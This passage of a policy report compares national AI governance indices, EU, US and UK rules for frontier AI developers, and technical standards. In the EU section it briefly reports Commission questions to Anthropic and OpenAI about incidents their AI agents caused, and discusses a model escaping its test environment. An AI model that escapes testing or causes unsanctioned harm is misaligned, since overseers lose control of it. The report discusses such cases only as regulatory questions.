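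The pattern holds even without the two most doubtful entries, Argentina's cybercrime unit and China's AI safety network. Six of the top ten countries then have an institution, compared with one of the other 30.

National rules show a similar but weaker pattern. Six of the top ten had both a law related to AI safety and a technical or policy framework, compared with three of the other 30 (Australia, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia). Most of these laws are about cybersecurity, so they are weaker evidence than the institutions.

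This is better evidence of a relationship than the correlations above, because it covers all 40 countries and does not count models, chips or investment. But it covers only whether AI safety institutions or rules exist.

### An index that leaves capability out

The rights-based index of Adams and colleagues does not count AI capability towards a country's score. The table below compares seven large economies on that index, the safety index and Stanford's 2024 ranking.

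| Country | Capability (Stanford) | Safety index | Adams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| China | 2 | 3 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| India | 4 | 15 | 46 |
| France | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Germany | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Canada | 14 | 7 | 25 |

Among these seven countries, capability has a rank correlation of 0.64 with the safety index and -0.46 with the index of Adams and colleagues. Both calculations use the same countries and the same capability ranking, so the sign changes only because the two indexes define governance differently.

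Seven countries are too few to establish a negative relationship, and a different seven might not show one. CAIDP's tiers show the same pattern, though, with Britain, France and Germany above the US and China. The shared focus on rights probably explains this better than the absence of capability measures does, since the safety index also has few of them. That shared focus also means the two indices aren't fully independent evidence.

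A ranking by binding rules would give yet another order. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and finds that only the EU and South Korea centre their policy on a comprehensive AI statute. The four most capable countries in Stanford's 2024 ranking take other approaches. The US relies on executive action and existing agencies, Britain on sector regulators that apply common principles, and China on platform and content rules backed by cybersecurity and data law. India combines development policy with data protection and is still building a governance structure.

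That doesn't make them the least regulated of the eight. The paper argues that researchers should assess a country's policies together, because a statute may depend on later guidance and on an agency with the power to apply it, while a detailed voluntary framework can still shape what companies do. Singapore and Japan, for example, rely mainly on guidance and coordination.

### AGILE's four types of country

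Zeng and colleagues also look for mismatches between AI development and governance. They sort AGILE's 40 countries into four types by their scores on the four pillars.

| Type | Examples | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All-round Leaders | US, China, Singapore, UK | High, even scores on all four pillars |
| Governance Overachievers | France, South Korea, Canada | Strong governance environment and instruments, weaker AI development and effectiveness |
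| Governance Shortfallers | Ireland, Israel, New Zealand | Rapid AI development, weaker governance instruments |
| Foundation Seekers | India, South Africa | Lower on all four, especially development and instruments |

The countries in the two middle rows are evidence that a country can have capability without governance, or the reverse. The types also avoid some of the circularity in AGILE's total score because they keep the pillars separate.

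The examples are less convincing. South Korea produced more notable AI models in 2025 than any country except the US and China, so it lags in development only compared with those two. Ireland is a shortfaller in AGILE, but Oxford Insights ranks it first of 195 governments on the governance pillar of its readiness index. In Zeng's own safety index, New Zealand is one of the nine countries that had both a safety-related law and a framework.

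India's place depends on how AGILE measures development. Most indicators combine a country's total with a figure per person or relative to GDP. India has many researchers and companies but also about 1.4 billion people, so the second figure lowers its score. The same method helps small, rich countries such as Ireland and New Zealand. Stanford's ranking puts India near the top for capability, and by that measure India would look more like a shortfaller than a country still building its foundations.

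### The part that national income plays

Rich countries can afford both computing power and capable regulators, so capability and governance could be correlated through income even if neither affects the other. If each had a correlation of 0.7 with income and they had no other connection, their correlation with each other would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. This is higher than the 0.43 in the worked example.

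AGILE's averages fit this explanation. High-income countries score 24 points higher than middle-income countries on development and 20 points higher on instruments. Comparing countries with similar incomes would be a fair test of whether the more capable ones still have better governance.

Income doesn't explain the mismatches, however. All six of AGILE's examples of overachievers and shortfallers are high-income countries, but governance is ahead of development in some and behind it in others. China is among the all-round leaders even though it is an upper-middle-income country and scores relatively low on general readiness to govern. Zeng and colleagues note that some poorer countries achieve relatively high governance scores while some wealthier ones don't.

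### Rules in countries without a frontier developer

Another way to separate governance from capability is to look only at places that build no frontier models, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues do in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has influence through its market, region or rules. They take their threshold from California's frontier AI law, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. France and Canada are borderline cases because they host Mistral AI and Cohere, which build general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated computing power.

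The team read the original laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, and recorded individual provisions instead of giving each document one score. It looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying the results
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

When the researchers confirmed that a jurisdiction had no provision in an area, they recorded that as a result, which avoids treating missing data as evidence that no law exists.

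Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so a country doesn't need a frontier developer to start writing rules about general-purpose AI. Eleven jurisdictions cover all four areas, but only five of them have more than one provision in each. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

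The rules also tend to apply to companies that use AI rather than those that build it. Prohibitions on how a system is used are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions agree on the form of governance but differ in how much force it has.

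Among jurisdictions without a frontier developer, national wealth and size don't seem to determine which are most ambitious in governing AI. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Some of these measures are still plans and may never become law. Still, frontier capability can't explain such differences among jurisdictions that all lack a frontier developer.

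Brazil is hard to rank against France and Germany because it has to write its own rules, while they already have binding rules for model developers through the EU. Counting only national provisions could make Brazil look more active than two countries whose residents have stronger protection. Counting EU law as well would put France and Germany ahead, but it would not show that either government had done more than Brazil's.

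The mapping leaves out the US and China, so it can't show whether they govern better than these twenty. It does show that the EU, which has no frontier developer, imposes one of the strongest legal duties on model developers.

### Safety research

Counting research papers can also make a country with a large AI sector look like a leader in governance. The *Global Index for AI Safety* counts 9,521 AI safety papers from China (28.8% of the total for the 40 countries it covers) and 9,319 from the US (28.1%). Germany is third with 1,816, and the UK is fourth with 1,772.

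These totals closely follow the amount of AI research each country produces. AGILE gives some countries' shares of all AI papers, based on the same database of computer science publications.

| Country | Share of all AI papers | Share of AI safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| China and the US together | About 60% | 57% |
| Germany | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Canada | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The two columns cover different periods, since AGILE counts a single year of papers and the safety index counts all papers up to 2024. Even so, China and the US seem to produce about as much safety research as their size would predict, so their first and second places are not evidence that they give safety unusual priority.

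The ranking is very different when countries are compared by the share of their own AI research that is about safety. Singapore comes first (9.1%), followed by Saudi Arabia (8.3%) and the UAE (7.7%). But Singapore produced only 745 safety papers, less than a twelfth of China's total, and Saudi Arabia produced 217.

The total matters to a government that wants to staff a safety institute, because it needs a large number of researchers. The share is better for judging whether a country's researchers give safety more attention than researchers elsewhere do. But the share is a weak measure of what governments do, because researchers can choose these topics without any public policy encouraging them to.

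Zeng's team also counts work on privacy and data security as safety research, so a country can have a high share without studying the risks of frontier models. Small countries' shares are sensitive to a few papers. Singapore's figures imply about 8,200 AI papers, so moving 80 of them from other topics to safety would raise its share by about one percentage point. The same change would raise China's share by less than a tenth of a point.

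## How do the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate AI developers?

The European Union has the most demanding binding rules of the three for companies that build frontier models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies and require them to withdraw a model. The United States, where most of these companies are based, has no federal law written for them. A few states have such laws, and the federal government has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no AI regulator, so existing regulators apply older laws.

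### The EU's rules for uses of AI

The AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts CVs, from the models inside them. A company's duties for a system depend on how it is used, and the European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, are legal but carry duties. At the next level, the main duty is openness, so companies must tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI. Most systems fall into the lowest level, which covers those that pose little or no risk.

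A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The newest ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It covers "nudification" apps as well as general image tools that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that a company relying on its terms of use alone would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

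Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers justified the delay on the grounds that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

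Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission's original proposal made the delay depend on whether standards were ready. The final law sets fixed dates, so delaying them again would require amending the law. The postponement will also have effects after 2027, because a high-risk system that goes on sale before the relevant date generally stays outside these rules unless its maker significantly changes the design.

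### The EU's rules for models

The Omnibus left the timetable for general-purpose AI models alone. Companies that provide these models have had duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of that part of the Act, lists what every provider must do:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
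- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before doing so, according to the Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act.

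Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) calculations. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

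Training computation is a crude guide to what a model can do, since xAI and Alibaba seem to have built similarly capable models with very different amounts of it. But before training starts, a company can predict how much computation it will use, while it can't reliably predict the model's abilities. The Commission can designate some of the models that the threshold misses, provided it hears about them.

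A provider of a model with systemic risk has four more duties under *Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay"; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, so two companies could test equally dangerous models, reach different conclusions about whether to release them, and both argue that they had complied.

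### The Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice that fills in some of this detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

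That chapter sets deadlines for meeting the Act's general duties. A company that signs it agrees to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and normally to give the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. For example, it is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model.

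In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 organisations that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

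Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it does so in some other adequate way. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission has said that for companies that sign, it will focus on checking whether they follow the Code. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, however. Only a harmonised standard (an official European technical standard) could do that.

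### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could ask developers to comply but couldn't punish them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that the AI Office still prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions with a company about its practices. If these aren't enough, the Office can take formal steps:

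1. It can demand documents and other information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it first did so on 24 August.
2. It can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or have independent experts do so. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted detailed procedures for this in July, including for access through the interfaces that software developers use.
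3. It can request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these range from steps to comply with the Act to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
4. It can impose a fine.

A company that ignores the request in the third step can be fined for that alone. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the cap would be €15 million, or 30% of its turnover, although the Act also requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

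It is less clear whether these powers apply to a model that a company is still testing. The issue came up in October 2026, when the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI questions about incidents their AI agents had caused. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market.

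The text of the Act gives some support to both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research and development before release. Yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, and the duty to notify can arise before training is complete. The Commission's reading seems sensible as policy, because an escaped model can do damage even if no one has put it on sale. A court might still find that the reading stretches the definition too far.

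### American federal policy

For a little over a year, the US federal government required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of safety tests. President Biden imposed these requirements in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which relied on a Cold War law on defence production. Because they rested on an executive order and not a new statute, President Trump could revoke them without Congress, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

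The main federal arrangement is now voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord has no legal penalties, but federal agencies can still use general laws, such as those on consumer protection, against AI companies.

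### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of the state legislation on frontier developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

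SB 53 directly addresses models that a company uses but has not released, while the AI Act's coverage of them is disputed. SB 53's penalties are much smaller than the AI Act's. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year. Bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost such a company more than the penalty.

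The law also lets each company write its own framework. California can penalise a company for breaking its published commitments, but has little power to object if they are weak. Each added commitment increases a company's legal risk, which gives it some reason to promise less.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 addresses a weakness of the Californian approach by adding annual audits, in which someone other than the developer checks whether it has done what it publicly said it would do.

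The 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers of certified models would have had a partial defence if sued for harm. Critics of such schemes worry that certifiers competing for customers will lower their standards, while supporters expect specialists to keep up with the technology better than a government department can.

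Other states have concentrated on how companies use AI, with mixed success. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, but in May 2026, after lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department, it replaced the Act with a law based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut passed a broad AI law the same month despite industry opposition.

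### The attempt to override state laws

A federal law can override, or "preempt", state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, so the state laws above remained valid unless a court ruled otherwise.

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a proposed ten-year ban, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is invalid where it conflicts with federal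 regulation.

EPIC argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission has the power to cancel state laws. This seems right about the president, whose executive order relies on lawsuits and funding for that reason. The Commission's argument is harder to dismiss, because federal law can override a conflicting state law even if Congress never said so. But the Commission has to show a real conflict with an existing federal law, which is difficult because there is hardly any federal law on frontier AI.

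Congress has a narrower proposal. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, who introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from adding new duties for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, subjects on which California, New York and Illinois have been legislating. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

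The November 2026 elections changed the bill's prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but another state could not allow 30 days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

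A federal minimum is easy to apply to deadlines but harder to apply to other requirements. If a state required an annual audit by a private firm and federal law required a less frequent inspection by officials, it wouldn't be obvious which protected people more, and a court would probably have to decide. A Democratic Congress would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto, so a federal minimum is far from certain.

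### The United Kingdom

British policy dates from a 2023 white paper, which gave existing regulators five principles to apply to AI: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest decisions. The principles are not law, and regulators apply them through powers they already have. The data protection regulator deals with personal data, Ofcom with online platforms, and the Financial Conduct Authority with banks.

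Britain's approach of regulating AI through existing sector regulators works reasonably well for a company that uses AI to approve mortgages, because the financial regulator already supervises mortgage lending. It fits frontier developers less well, because a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone puts it to use. No British regulator is responsible for checking, before release, whether a new model could help someone attack a power grid. The national AI safety institute tests for such abilities, but developers take part voluntarily.

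The Labour Party promised to close this gap in its 2024 manifesto, which proposed binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. More than two years later there was still no bill, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 did not list one. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, but the committee can't make the government legislate.

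### One release in three places

Suppose an American company with an annual turnover of $20 billion releases a chatbot in all three places on 1 February 2027. The model behind it took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The company has signed the whole EU Code and the White House Accord, and the rules in force or scheduled as of December 2026 haven't changed.

| By when | What the company must do | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
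|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after it learns that training will pass 10²⁵ calculations | Notify the EU of the model | European Commission | $600 million |
| Before EU release | Appoint a representative; prepare documentation and a copyright policy; evaluate and secure the model | AI Office, on request; companies that build on the model | $600 million, and withdrawal of the model |
| At EU release | Publish the training summary; submit the model report under the Code | The public; AI Office | $600 million |
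| Before UK release | Assess risks to personal data, if they are likely to be high | Data protection regulator, if high risks remain | $800 million for the most serious data protection breaches |
| At US release | Publish a report on the model under SB 53 | The public | $1 million per violation |
| Normally every three months | Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
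| From 1 January 2027 | Follow New York's rules on safety frameworks and incidents | New York's new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million |

The company must also undergo annual audits under Illinois' law. In the EU, its chatbot must tell users it is an AI, and any images or text it generates must carry marks that software can detect. The US federal government has no right to a report on the model. The accord commits the company to appointing an external auditor, but the company would face no legal penalty for failing to do so.

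The EU's requirements apply first, probably months before a model's release, because a company planning the training knows roughly how much computation it will use. The company must give the Commission the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The UK has the fewest rules for developers but a larger maximum fine than the AI Act sets for model providers, because the British fine comes from data protection law, which allows up to 4% of worldwide turnover. If the chatbot also falls under the Online Safety Act, for example because it searches the web, Ofcom can fine the company up to 10%, or $2 billion. Neither fine is for building a dangerous model. The EU has comparable laws on privacy and online platforms, so the company's total exposure there is larger than the table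 suggests.

Suppose that in March thieves copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, along with a database of users' conversations. The company has 72 hours to tell data protection regulators in Britain and the EU about the conversations. The Code gives it five days to tell the AI Office about the weights. New York's 72-hour deadline also applies if the theft counts as a safety incident under the state's law.

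If a company's model weights were stolen, it might not have to tell California. SB 53 makes the theft a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The company would then have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there were an imminent danger to life. In Britain, the company would have no AI-specific duty to tell anyone if the thieves had taken only the weights and no personal data.

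### Binding and voluntary duties

| | Binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for most general-purpose models. Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk | Signing the Code of Practice |
| US, federal | General laws only, such as consumer protection | White House Accord |
| US, states | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports in California, and similar duties in New York from January 2027. Annual audits in Illinois | Certification, as in the 2025 form of SB 813 |
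| UK | General laws only, such as data protection and online safety | The 2023 principles; letting the safety institute test models |

The two columns overlap in practice. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under it when setting fines. California makes a company's published promises legally binding. The White House Accord has not gained similar legal weight so far.

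### The case for and against each approach

The Commission argues that the AI Act gives people confidence in AI and gives companies clear obligations. A single set of rules covers 27 countries, and the same regulator can question every large developer that sells there. Kaplan objects that Europe has chosen the wrong path altogether, and Meta has accused the Commission of stifling innovation with its work on general-purpose AI. The postponement of the high-risk rules partly supports the critics, because the EU set a date for those rules before the standards and authorities were ready. It is weaker evidence against the rules for models, which took effect on schedule.

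A different criticism is that the EU will enforce too little. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found that the AI Office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Commission plans to place more trust in companies that sign the Code and to limit what it monitors, so complaints and warnings from others may matter a great deal. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

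Defenders of American state laws say states acted because Congress didn't. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate in December. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle subjects such as fraud and children's safety. The National Governors Association took a similar position in November, with support from both parties, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

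Technology companies want a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says that differing state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. He cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and nearly all of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

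Schruers's argument is stronger for rules on the use of AI than for rules on frontier developers. His example comes from online safety, where small companies may face many state laws. SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York's law resembles it closely, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. State penalties are tiny for companies of this size, which is a more serious problem with relying on states. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to adopt the strongest state protections as national law, which would give companies more consistent rules without weakening them.

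British governments have defended their approach as flexible, because regulators who know a sector can judge risks in context and change guidance faster than Parliament can change a statute. The EU had to amend its high-risk rules before they took effect, which supports this defence. But the defence doesn't apply well to frontier models, whose most serious risks are not confined to any one sector. The two-year wait for a frontier bill also suggests that the government accepted, at least when it took office, that existing laws were not enough.

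People in Britain probably benefit from foreign rules. A developer that tests a model to meet EU rules is likely to release the same model in the UK, and anyone can read the reports it publishes under California's rules. But British authorities have no right to the more detailed documents it gives the AI Office, and the Act requires the Office to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential.

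## How do the three make and use technical standards for AI?

The European Union treats technical standards as a way to comply with its AI Act, but by early December 2026 only one of the standards it needs had legal effect. The United States relies mainly on a federal agency's voluntary framework, though contracts and some state laws give companies more reason to follow it. The United Kingdom helps write European and international standards and hopes a market of independent checkers will get companies to follow them.

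### What a standard adds to a law

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree how to do something and how to check that someone has done it. Laws usually leave out this detail. Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for controlling their own work. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a note by the law firm CMS, explains that the draft standard for Article 17 turns this duty into controls that a company can carry out and an auditor can inspect.

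Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications, and the law requires it to manage the risk that the software discriminates. A standard can specify who must approve the tests, which records to keep and when to test again, so an inspector can ask for the records instead of arguing about what "manage" means. The company may use another method, but it must then persuade the inspector that this method complies with the law.

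### From the Commission's request to legal effect

In the EU, private organisations write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. The process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request. European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas, all for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
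2. Experts who joined JTC 21 through their national standards bodies write a draft. Seven Commission officials may attend and advise, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The national bodies put the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

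Once a standard is cited, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, and the authorities have to prove otherwise. The European Parliament and member states can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. The EU's Court of Justice treats cited standards as part of EU law and has ruled that the public interest requires their disclosure.

None of the ten areas is specifically about general-purpose models, so developers of frontier models have the Code of Practice to follow but no harmonised standard.

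### One standard finished, the rest late

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption covers only the duties in Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company that fully complies with EN 18286 may still have to show by other means that its software is accurate and secure.

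| Standard | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (automatic records of what a system does) | Draft, publication planned for May 2027 |

JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. But some of the published ones, such as a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, don't give anyone a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

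The Commission made its first request in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The next deadline was August 2026 according to a timeline from the Council of the EU, but August 2025 according to Politis' *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a Cypriot newspaper's summary of a European Parliament research note. JTC 21 missed both deadlines. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry about eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282*. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

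One cause was probably that the experts started work more than a year before the EU published the final Act. Another was the quality of the drafts. When the Commission reviewed all of them in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the formal vote on delayed standards if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the standard's next version. If a consumer group finds a flaw during the enquiry, the text may therefore take legal effect before the flaw is fixed.

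The delay was one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The new date for recruitment software, December 2027, may still leave companies little time. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and takes as long to gain legal effect, companies will have roughly three months to adapt to it.

The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if harmonised standards are not delivered or are inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

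### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST is not a regulator, and companies can choose whether to use the framework. It has four functions, which the seller of recruitment software might apply like this:

- **Govern:** decide who is responsible for the software's risks and who can stop its release.
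- **Map:** work out where employers will use it and which applicants it could harm.
- **Measure:** test whether it rejects some groups more often than others.
- **Manage:** fix the worst problems, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring.

The NIST framework does not set a threshold that a system must meet. Two companies could find the same difference in rejection rates, make opposite decisions about selling the software, and both say they had followed the framework. This makes the framework adaptable to almost any use of AI but hard to enforce.

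Contracts can give the framework some force. If an employer's contract requires the seller to follow the framework, ignoring it is a breach. State law can do something similar. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have rewarded companies for following NIST guidance or an international standard, but the state replaced the Act before it took effect. California requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

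These laws give companies less certainty than a European citation does. In Texas, a company must show that it qualifies for the defence, whereas in the EU the authorities must overcome the presumption. The American framework is also easier to change for political reasons. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Because Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, a revision by NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

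In February 2026 NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. It supports industry-led standards, open technical protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters because a bank, for example, needs to know whose instructions an agent is following before moving money.

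The EU's list of ten areas has no separate entry for agents, although its general requirements can apply to them. The US may therefore have more influence on agent standards, at least early on. But a protocol that lets agents from different companies communicate mainly helps industry, and does not by itself require anyone to test the agents for safety.

### British standards and the market for assurance

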